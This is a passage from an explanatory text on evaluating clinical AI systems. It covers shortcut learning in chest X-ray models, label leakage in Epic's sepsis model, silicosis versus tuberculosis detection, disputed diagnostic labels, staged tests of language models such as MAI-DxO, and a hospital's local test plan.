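Many hospitals check only the subgroups their records identify, such as age, sex or scanner type. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures do not always match these subgroups, and that training methods designed to protect the group with the worst results usually need some information about who belongs to it.

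The subgroup also has to be large enough to measure. If the model detects 20 of 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 28% to 54%. If it detects 2 of 5, the interval runs from 12% to 77%, which is too wide to be useful. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to mark the relevant subgroups in the test data and to make each one large enough for a meaningful result. One way is to collect extra atypical cases, then weight them back to their real share when calculating the overall figure.

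### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being part of the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out the air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). An X-ray taken afterwards shows the tube and is usually still labelled as pneumothorax, so a model can learn to detect the tube rather than the collapsed lung.

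Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this fault in a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, although 80% of pneumothoraces in the test set had one. The model's overall AUROC of 0.87 matched the published results for such models, but its AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. Patients without a drain have not had treatment, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

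#### Hiding part of the image

A developer can look for shortcuts without knowing what they are by hiding the part of the image that shows the disease. If the model still gives the right answer, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025) with 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions. They trained separate models on full images, images with the lungs hidden and images showing only the lungs.

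A model still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74 when a rectangle covered the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. For all five conditions, the models trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident who saw a sample of the images with the lungs hidden found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still in view.

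Some of the remaining signal may be legitimate, because fluid can collect just outside the hidden area and the outline of that area still shows the shape of the lungs. But on X-rays from a different collection, the models trained on images with the lungs hidden had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, as would be expected if they had learned peculiarities of the first collection. The models trained on full images also did poorly there, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

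#### Shortcuts that the tests miss

Masking needs only an outline of the relevant area, which software can often draw. But it cannot expose a shortcut inside that area, as Sourget and colleagues found with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the whole disc. A large disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

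In this case, masking suggested that nothing was wrong. The AUROC was 0.78 when only the disc was visible, and close to chance when the disc was hidden. The researchers then enlarged the visible area slightly in one group of patients and not in the other, and the AUROC rose to 1.0. The model was evidently sensitive to size, so its predictions may have been based partly on the size of the disc instead of signs of damage. Disc size varies between populations, so such a model could do worse in groups that were scarce in its training data.

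Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, an explanation method that hides small patches of an image and measures how much the output changes, but it did not reveal the problem either. It highlighted the disc, which it would have done whether the model was using the disc's size or its central hollow.

Explanation methods are more useful when the shortcut lies elsewhere in the image. SHAP showed that the chest X-ray model was using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. In *The Case for Local AI Development*, Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) made similar maps for three chest X-ray models with accuracies of 80.1%, 80.2% and 95.5%. In their published examples, the first model focused on the wrong lung, the second on the diseased spot, and the third, which was the most accurate, on a letter "J" in the corner of the image.

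Developers can also run automatic shortcut detectors, but their results often conflict. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, tested 12 of them on artificial data in which they had planted shortcuts of known strength. Three detectors always raised an alarm on data with no shortcut, and four never raised one, even for the strongest shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to raise an alarm removed the false alarms, but this rule would have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five detected. Most such detectors also need a record of the suspected feature, such as the patient's sex. They show that the network's internal numbers contain this feature, which does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it.

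Once somebody suspects a shortcut, a direct test is better. If the suspected shortcut is a chest drain, the test is to report results separately for patients without one.

### Records shaped by treatment

Hospital records describe patients who were already being treated, and treatment changes the outcomes a model learns from. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the mid-1990s, when a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One program learned a set of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

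Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using a model based on this pattern to keep asthma patients at home would have removed the treatment that lowered their death rate.

More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. If all of them go to intensive care, more records would make the estimate of the 5% more precise but add no information about the 20%.

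The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they knew how to correct the asthma pattern in a neural network, they could not see what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

#### Reading the model

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

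log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. On 4,352 test patients, the model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, so in this case readability did not reduce performance.

Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more care. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. Doctors probably had not ordered the test for people who looked well, so a model can learn from a missing result how a doctor judged the patient.

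Finding a misleading effect is easier than repairing it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing such models and uses it to delete the asthma effect. The edited model gives asthma no effect on risk, although untreated asthma patients are probably at higher risk. An expert could raise the model's risk for asthma by hand, but the records cannot show by how much. Retraining without asthma as an input might not work either, because another input, such as wheezing, could take its place.

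This check needs inputs with a clear medical meaning, an interpretable model and clinicians willing to review every curve. It works poorly for raw images, and clinicians will miss a false pattern that looks plausible.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. In 2018, Epic Systems, a major supplier of hospital record software, released a model that gives every inpatient a risk score several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

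The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developer used billing codes to identify sepsis in the training cases, and dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Its inputs also included antibiotics.

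In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis patients. About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis patients.

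#### Testing it before clinicians had acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the remaining accuracy came from the clinicians. They calculated the model's performance three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For the last calculation, they discarded every score produced after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest that somebody already suspected sepsis.

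| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In the last row, 5% of alerts were right, about the same as picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the formal criteria, so the model's performance in the earlier tests came mostly from data that reflected what clinicians already knew. This fault is known as label leakage.

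Part of the fall came simply from cutting the stays short. Early in a stay there are fewer results to work with, and because each stay was represented by its highest score, a shorter stay had fewer chances of a high one. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Both can be true, since an alert might speed up care that a clinician has begun to consider. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that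 sepsis is harder to tell from other illnesses in sicker patients, which would make this partly a problem of look-alike conditions.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

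This is a large improvement, although false alarms remain common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

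In the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, live alerts could have influenced what doctors ordered. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians during 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Using Sepsis-3, a common research definition, they found an AUROC of 0.89. It did not fall when they removed scores produced after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed those after the first lactate order. The new version therefore gives early warning, but some of its accuracy still depends on a clinician already suspecting sepsis.

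To repeat this check, a hospital needs the time of every score and every relevant order. The check cannot detect suspicion that nobody recorded, such as a nurse asking a doctor to take another look. It also cannot find sepsis that everyone missed, because Sepsis-3 as these studies applied it requires cultures and antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but nobody suspected or treated it, the patient would count as not having sepsis and a correct alert would count as a false alarm.

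### A look-alike missing from the training population

Silicosis is scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust, and it is common among former gold miners in southern Africa. On a chest X-ray it can look like tuberculosis or hide it. The same people are often at risk of both, because silica dust makes tuberculosis more likely even without silicosis. The diagnosis affects their treatment and their right to compensation.

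Software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays is widely available, and the World Health Organization endorses it for screening. Most of it was trained on images with little or no silicosis. Terespolsky and colleagues report that current systems have AUROCs above 0.90, and above 0.98 for the best, for distinguishing tuberculosis, silicosis or a combination of the two from normal lungs. For picking out tuberculosis alone from a mixture of all three, the best system's AUROC fell to 0.81.

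Testing a system against normal lungs can be misleading. Suppose a system wrongly reports tuberculosis in 5% of people with normal lungs and 50% of people with silicosis. Among 1,000 people without tuberculosis in a general population, perhaps 10 have silicosis, and the system produces about 55 false positives. Among 1,000 former miners without tuberculosis, of whom 300 have silicosis, it produces 185.

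Terespolsky and colleagues also gave a publicly available model about 2,000 X-rays from silica-exposed miners, along with images from an international collection. They plotted the model's internal numbers for each image on a map that places similar images close together. The international images separated clearly into those with and without tuberculosis. The miners' images formed a single cluster that mixed the two, and even images from miners without tuberculosis lay closer to the international images with tuberculosis than to those without it. This pattern fits the drop in AUROC, but it is only suggestive evidence because the researchers made no statistical comparison and such maps can distort distances.

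Halving the image resolution reduced the accuracy of silicosis detection by up to 5% but left tuberculosis detection unchanged or slightly better. A developer who chose the image size with only tuberculosis in mind would have had no reason to notice the drop in silicosis accuracy.

#### The case for local development

Terespolsky and colleagues conclude that public institutions in the region should build their own systems. Silicosis is rare worldwide, so companies have little commercial reason to collect images of it. Adapting an imported model with a small local collection may leave its original biases in place. Local teams know which diseases occur together. If they publish their data and methods, others can check their work.

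There is stronger evidence for using local data than for building the system locally. Terespolsky and colleagues do not show that a locally built system outperforms an imported one, and they cite one commercial product that detected silicosis with reasonable accuracy in this population. For Epic's second sepsis model, the company supplied the design and hospitals supplied the data, but all four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned the model, so nobody knows how much the tuning contributed. Whoever builds the system, somebody has to test it on local patients with each look-alike condition, which requires local images with trustworthy diagnoses. Such testing cannot reveal a disease that local doctors do not recognise or that arrives later, which is one reason to audit the system after launch.

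### Labels on which experts disagree

All of these checks compare the model with a reference diagnosis, which may itself be uncertain. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

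The patients and the scores were identical, but one definition produced nearly two and a half times as many cases as another. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the three AUROCs. The timing is also open to dispute. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives four hours' warning by that definition could still alert three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

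Wrong labels distort the score of a good model. If 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a model that is right about every patient will appear 90% accurate, and one that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score higher. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2021 study, where the physician reviewers often disagreed about pneumonia, a difference of a few percentage points between models could easily come from errors in the labels.

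Homeyer and colleagues recommend that several experts from different hospitals label the test cases, and that developers record any remaining disagreement and the reason for it. A team can then report results separately for agreed and disputed cases, and repeat the calculation under each definition in common use. This check requires the individual experts' answers, which many public collections do not include. It cannot find a mistake that all the experts share. To find one, the team needs later evidence, such as a laboratory culture, an operation or the course of the illness.

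## Testing the system on incomplete and ambiguous cases

A model trained on sound data can still fail when little is known yet about a patient, and many tests of clinical AI never include such a case. Exam questions contain every fact needed to answer them and few irrelevant ones. Doctors who publish case reports already know the diagnosis and have chosen which findings to mention. A report on the breathless 70-year-old with COPD, written after her discharge, would probably include a BNP result and an ultrasound scan of her heart, neither of which is available when she arrives.

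Missing information can change a model's score a great deal. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical X-rays, knowing one item of each patient's history cut the lowest possible error rate from 40% to 14%. If every test case includes that item, a model will look much more accurate than it can be in a clinic where staff often fail to record it.

A staged test reveals facts in the order a clinician would learn them and requires an answer at each stage. For a breathless patient, the model might first receive the complaint, age and vital signs, then the history and examination, then the blood results and X-ray. Other tests make the model request each fact. The 2024 paper *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* describes a test based on patients with acute abdominal pain, in which the model must request an examination, a laboratory test or a scan,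 or else commit to a diagnosis. A fixed order tests only how well a model interprets the facts it is given, while a test with requests also shows whether the model would have obtained them.

### Twenty-one models on 29 staged cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 language models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4. Each case covered the differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment, along with some other questions, and the model had access to everything earlier in the case. Each model completed the full set of cases three times, answering 258 questions per run, for a total of 16,254 responses across all models.

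The models did worst on differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down. They advise against using the models without supervision to make decisions about patients.

#### What counted as a failure

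For each question, the model had to select every listed condition that applied. A medical student compared its answer with the answer key and marked it correct only if it included all the correct conditions and no wrong ones.

Under this rule, a model can fail most questions while being right about most options. Suppose a question has ten options and the model has an 85% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the model fails about 80% of such questions.

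The models' average accuracy over all questions was between 81% and 90%. In a regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 8 percentage points lower than on the choice of tests and 21 points lower than on the final diagnosis. Gaps this small are possible only if partly correct lists of possible diagnoses received partial credit.

TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported that the models failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Those failures were incomplete or overlong lists of possible diagnoses, and the study involved no patients, so the figure does not mean that AI misdiagnoses 80% of patients, as a hurried reader might conclude. The same article notes that the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had comprehensive information.

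The study has other limitations. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, so the models could probably do better than these results. The cases are public, and some models may have seen them in training. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how many would have passed under the same rule. The failure rate also cannot show that models settle on one answer too early, because a list that is too long fails just as one that is too short does.

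#### A combined score

Rao and colleagues also combined the five question types into one number. They plotted the model's accuracy on each type along one of five equally spaced axes, joined the points and calculated the enclosed area as a share of the maximum. If s₁ to s₅ are the five accuracies in the order of the axes, this works out as:

score = (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) / 5

The score was meant to reward models without weak spots. A model with 80% accuracy on all five types scores 0.64, and Grok 4 averaged 0.78. However, the score also depends on the order of the axes. A model with three perfect accuracies and two zeros would score 0.4 if the zeros were adjacent and 0.2 if they were not. In practice, ranking the models by this score gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by plain accuracy. A hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies, since it may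 want a system for only one of these tasks.

### Revising a diagnosis when a new fact arrives

A staged test gives a series of answers, but it does not directly measure how much each fact should have changed the model's assessment. Medical schools have long used script concordance tests for this purpose. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives one new fact, and rates its effect on the likelihood of that diagnosis from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Experts often disagree on these ratings, so the scoring uses the answers of a panel. Under the usual rule, an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

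Suppose the possible diagnosis is pneumonia and the new fact is a raised BNP. Six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. An answer of −1 earns 1 point, −2 earns 0.5 and 0 earns 0.17. A model that answers −2 treats heart failure as ruling out pneumonia, although a patient can have both.

McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from 10 international collections for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which led to a paper in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), even models designed for reasoning scored much lower on them than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which suggests overconfidence. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reported that the models often did worse than senior residents, who are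 doctors nearing the end of specialist training.

A script concordance test measures agreement with a panel, which may itself be wrong. Language models did better on numerical probabilities in a study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The study used five primary care cases in which 553 clinicians had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. For one heart condition, o1-preview's estimates after the test were also much closer to the reference values. Five cases are too few to settle how well models update their estimates, but they show that poor updating on one kind of test need not carry over to another.

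*ER-Reason* (2025) applies the script concordance method to real emergency notes. Its questions cover three to five possible diagnoses for each patient, with new facts added at triage, the emergency doctor's assessment and admission. Two emergency doctors rated each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements. A hospital could build a local test the same way, but it would take a good deal of its doctors' time.

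#### Uncertainty lost in a summary

A model can also make a diagnosis sound more certain without any new facts. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three language models summarised or revised 1,200 clinical documents in which annotators had marked how certain each diagnosis was. With ordinary instructions, the models preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time. Of the diagnoses they kept, they rewrote about two in five as definite. More careful instructions helped only slightly.

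"Possible pneumonia" in the triage note could become "pneumonia" in a summary, and a second model might then treat the diagnosis as settled. The test should therefore include every summarising step the live system will use.

### Taking a history and noticing what is missing

In CRAFT-MD, a test published in 2025, one language model plays the patient and the model under test must question it. This shows whether a model that does well on a written case can also collect the facts itself. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery exam questions, and some of the simulated patients were not fully conscious. Accuracy fell when the models had to hold a conversation instead of reading the written case. It recovered somewhat when a separate program gave them structured access to scans and other objective findings, so part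 of the difficulty was getting the facts.

A simulated patient may be more cooperative than a real one, or may leave out something a real patient would volunteer. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a trial of Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, in which 98 real patients in Boston used it before an urgent primary care appointment in 2025. The clinicians watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety. They found one invented statement and added a clarification in five cases.

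The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it had no full medical record and could not examine patients. But the clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere and excluded some groups, such as patients with psychiatric complaints, so the trial provides little evidence about the most dangerous look-alike conditions.

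#### A missing image

A question may refer to an image the model never received, for example because an upload failed. If the model gives a diagnosis anyway, a doctor might assume it had examined the image.

Accuracy alone may not reveal that a model has failed to report a missing image. In the chest X-ray study by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 was as accurate without the image as with it, because it relied on the accompanying text. The test therefore needs a separate score for whether the model reports that the image is missing. This is a narrow form of abstention, which later benchmarks measure more broadly.

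### OpenAI's o1 and two doctors on real emergency patients

In their main experiment, Brodeur and colleagues found that AI did better than doctors when facts were scarce, although the results so far might suggest the opposite. They took 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave o1 and two experienced specialists in internal medicine the text of each patient's record at three points. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or o1 had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

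| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better doctor by about 12 percentage points at triage and 3 at admission. Its advantage was statistically significant only at the first two stages.

The Boston results are compatible with the finding by Rao and colleagues that models do worse early in a case. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in a third of patients, though the doctors missed it more often. The studies also used different scoring rules. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for any list that contained the diagnosis, regardless of how many wrong suggestions it included, whereas Rao and colleagues failed any list with even one wrong option. Under the first rule, a model can get credit for a list of five that includes the right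 condition only because it covers nearly everything plausible. Under the second, a harmless extra suggestion gets the same failing mark as a missed heart attack.

The comparison used only text, so these doctors couldn't see how hard a patient was breathing, as a doctor in the room could. Hospital staff who had already met the patient chose which triage facts to write down. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since emergency doctors often must decide whom to treat first and where to send a patient before anyone knows the diagnosis.

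On a set of teaching cases, the researchers also measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in each list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for the doctors or GPT-4. The model was clearly more accurate overall, but this result does not show that it was also safer. With only 18 cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of AI with unaided doctors, including the one above, and the AI scored higher on accuracy in all of them. In one simulated emergency department, an AI system diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for doctors, and requested more of the relevant procedures. The simulated patients had only eight different diagnoses, and a program generated what they said from discharge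 summaries.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a harder test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Every visit and test adds to an estimated bill.

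Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the others watch the cost and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, also running on o3, asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

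In this first version of the study, MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% at its most expensive setting. The 21 doctors averaged 20%, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online references, partly because the published cases were online. All were generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist.

In October 2026, *Science* published a revised study in which the doctors could consult reference material. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

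| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors still worked without specialists or colleagues. The emergency cases matter more for ordinary care, and the gap there was smaller but still large.

#### What the simulation made easier

If a doctor or model ordered a test that the original case did not mention, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result. Nori and colleagues did this because the reply "not available" had hinted that the request was off track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

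However, the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis, so the results it invented would tend to fit that diagnosis, whereas real results can be borderline, late or wrong. The journal cases also included no healthy patients or minor illnesses, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that tends to suggest rare diseases would do well on such cases but might send many ordinary patients for unnecessary tests.

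#### Newer models

Much of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the complex cases. Adding the orchestrator raised this by about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash improved far more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

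Inc. Russia reports results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The orchestrator raised the model's accuracy on the complex cases from 72% to almost 87%, but accuracy on the emergency cases was about 85% with or without the orchestrator. GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5 on the complex cases. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an update will improve every part of a system, and should repeat its tests on the exact version and settings it plans to use.

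### Is broader training the cure?

The emergency results are a good argument for broad training. The narrow model for acute respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues has no label for pulmonary embolism, whereas a general language model can suggest that diagnosis when the findings fit. Broad training may also help more than extra medical training. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, general models outperformed specialised clinical tools.

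A program built for one task can still outperform language models at that task. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's findings to the profiles of rare genetic diseases. Every system received the same coded list of findings for each of 5,213 published cases with confirmed diagnoses. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first or in its top ten.

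| System | First | First ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best general model | 23.6% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19% | 31% |

All three medical language models did worse than all four general ones, which fits the result in *Nature Medicine*. Reese and colleagues suggest that the general models may have benefited from their larger size and training budgets.

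The comparison favoured Exomiser in some ways. Exomiser is designed for coded findings, while a language model can also use a doctor's full description, which had been removed from these cases. The Monarch Initiative developed both Exomiser and the software that wrote the prompts. The newest language model in the study dates from early 2025, so current models might match Exomiser.

Exomiser normally also uses genetic data, which the researchers withheld from every system. In an earlier study of 4,877 other patients, Exomiser had that data and ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because finding a gene is a different task from naming a disease. But a DNA sequence can clearly separate diseases that look the same on examination, and a language model cannot learn a patient's sequence from medical texts.

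Another option is to build specialised systems on top of strong general models. Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician" combines a module that talks to the patient with one that checks the conversation for safety. In a blind comparison on 98 primary care questions, doctors preferred its answers to those of GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. In simulated video visits, though, experienced doctors were better than the system at spotting critical warning signs and examining the patient.

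Broad training mainly helps with diagnoses that were absent from a narrow system's training data. It does not supply missing facts about the patient, and a narrow system may still be better where its inputs suit the question. A hospital that already has a good specialised tool should therefore compare it with a general model on the same local patients before replacing it.

### A test plan

A hospital can build a local test from its own records. For each case, the team needs a trustworthy final diagnosis and the time each fact became available. It should leave out anything written later, including discharge summaries, because the author already knew how the illness turned out.

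#### Reveal the facts in stages

At each stage, the model gives a short list of diagnoses with probabilities and names the next fact it would request. The team should limit the list, perhaps to five diagnoses, so that the model cannot succeed by listing every possible condition. The team should also run each case several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Clinicians can take the same test with the same facts to provide a fair baseline, though the test leaves out what they would learn at the bedside.

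A model whose accuracy rises from one stage to the next is using at least some of the new information. If its first answer rarely changes, the team should look for cases where a later fact ought to have changed it.

#### Match the look-alikes in pairs

The two cases in each pair differ only in the fact that separates the conditions. For example, a breathless patient has a normal BNP in the pneumonia case and a very high BNP in the heart failure case. Clinicians should check that both versions are medically plausible, because changing one result can make the rest of the case inconsistent.

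The model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both cases right. If it answers "pneumonia" every time, it will get half of the cases right but earn no credit for any pair.

#### Remove the deciding fact

The team then makes a version of each pair without the fact that separates the two conditions. The model should keep both conditions on its list and, if asked what other information is needed, name the missing fact. The live system's deferral rules should determine whether it requests that fact or passes the case to a clinician.

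In the earlier example, a history item was present in 320 of 400 heart failure patients and 60 of 600 pneumonia patients. These counts show what the probabilities should be.

| History item | Correct probability of heart failure |
|---|---|
| Present | 84% |
| Absent | 13% |
| Not recorded | 40% |

The 40% figure holds only if staff forget to record the item equally often in both conditions. A model that gives 13% when the item is missing is wrongly treating a question nobody asked as if the answer were no. To test how the model handles missing images, the team should remove the file but leave the sentence that refers to it, then count how often the model describes a scan it never received.

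#### Score the dangerous misses separately

Before the test, clinicians should agree on which conditions could kill or disable a patient if missed. Suppose two models each make 20 errors on 200 cases that include 20 pulmonary embolisms.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed embolisms | Other errors | Sensitivity for embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 12 | 8 | 40% |

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, although model B misses six times as many embolisms. In real tests, too, medical knowledge is an imperfect guide to safety. The NOHARM benchmark, based on 100 real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice, checked recommendations from 31 language models for potential harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that potentially severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases, and that safety was only moderately correlated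 with scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.

The team also needs to test the model on enough dangerous cases. If the model misses none of 20 embolisms, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at a 95% confidence level. If it misses none of 100, the upper limit is about 3%. Most hospitals see fewer than 100 cases of a rare emergency in a year, so they may have to pool cases with other hospitals.

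The test should also include healthy people and patients with minor illnesses. Without them, a model could avoid every dangerous miss by suspecting an embolism in everyone who is short of breath, and the team would not see how many unnecessary CT scans this would cause.

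## Finding out where clinical judgement adds information

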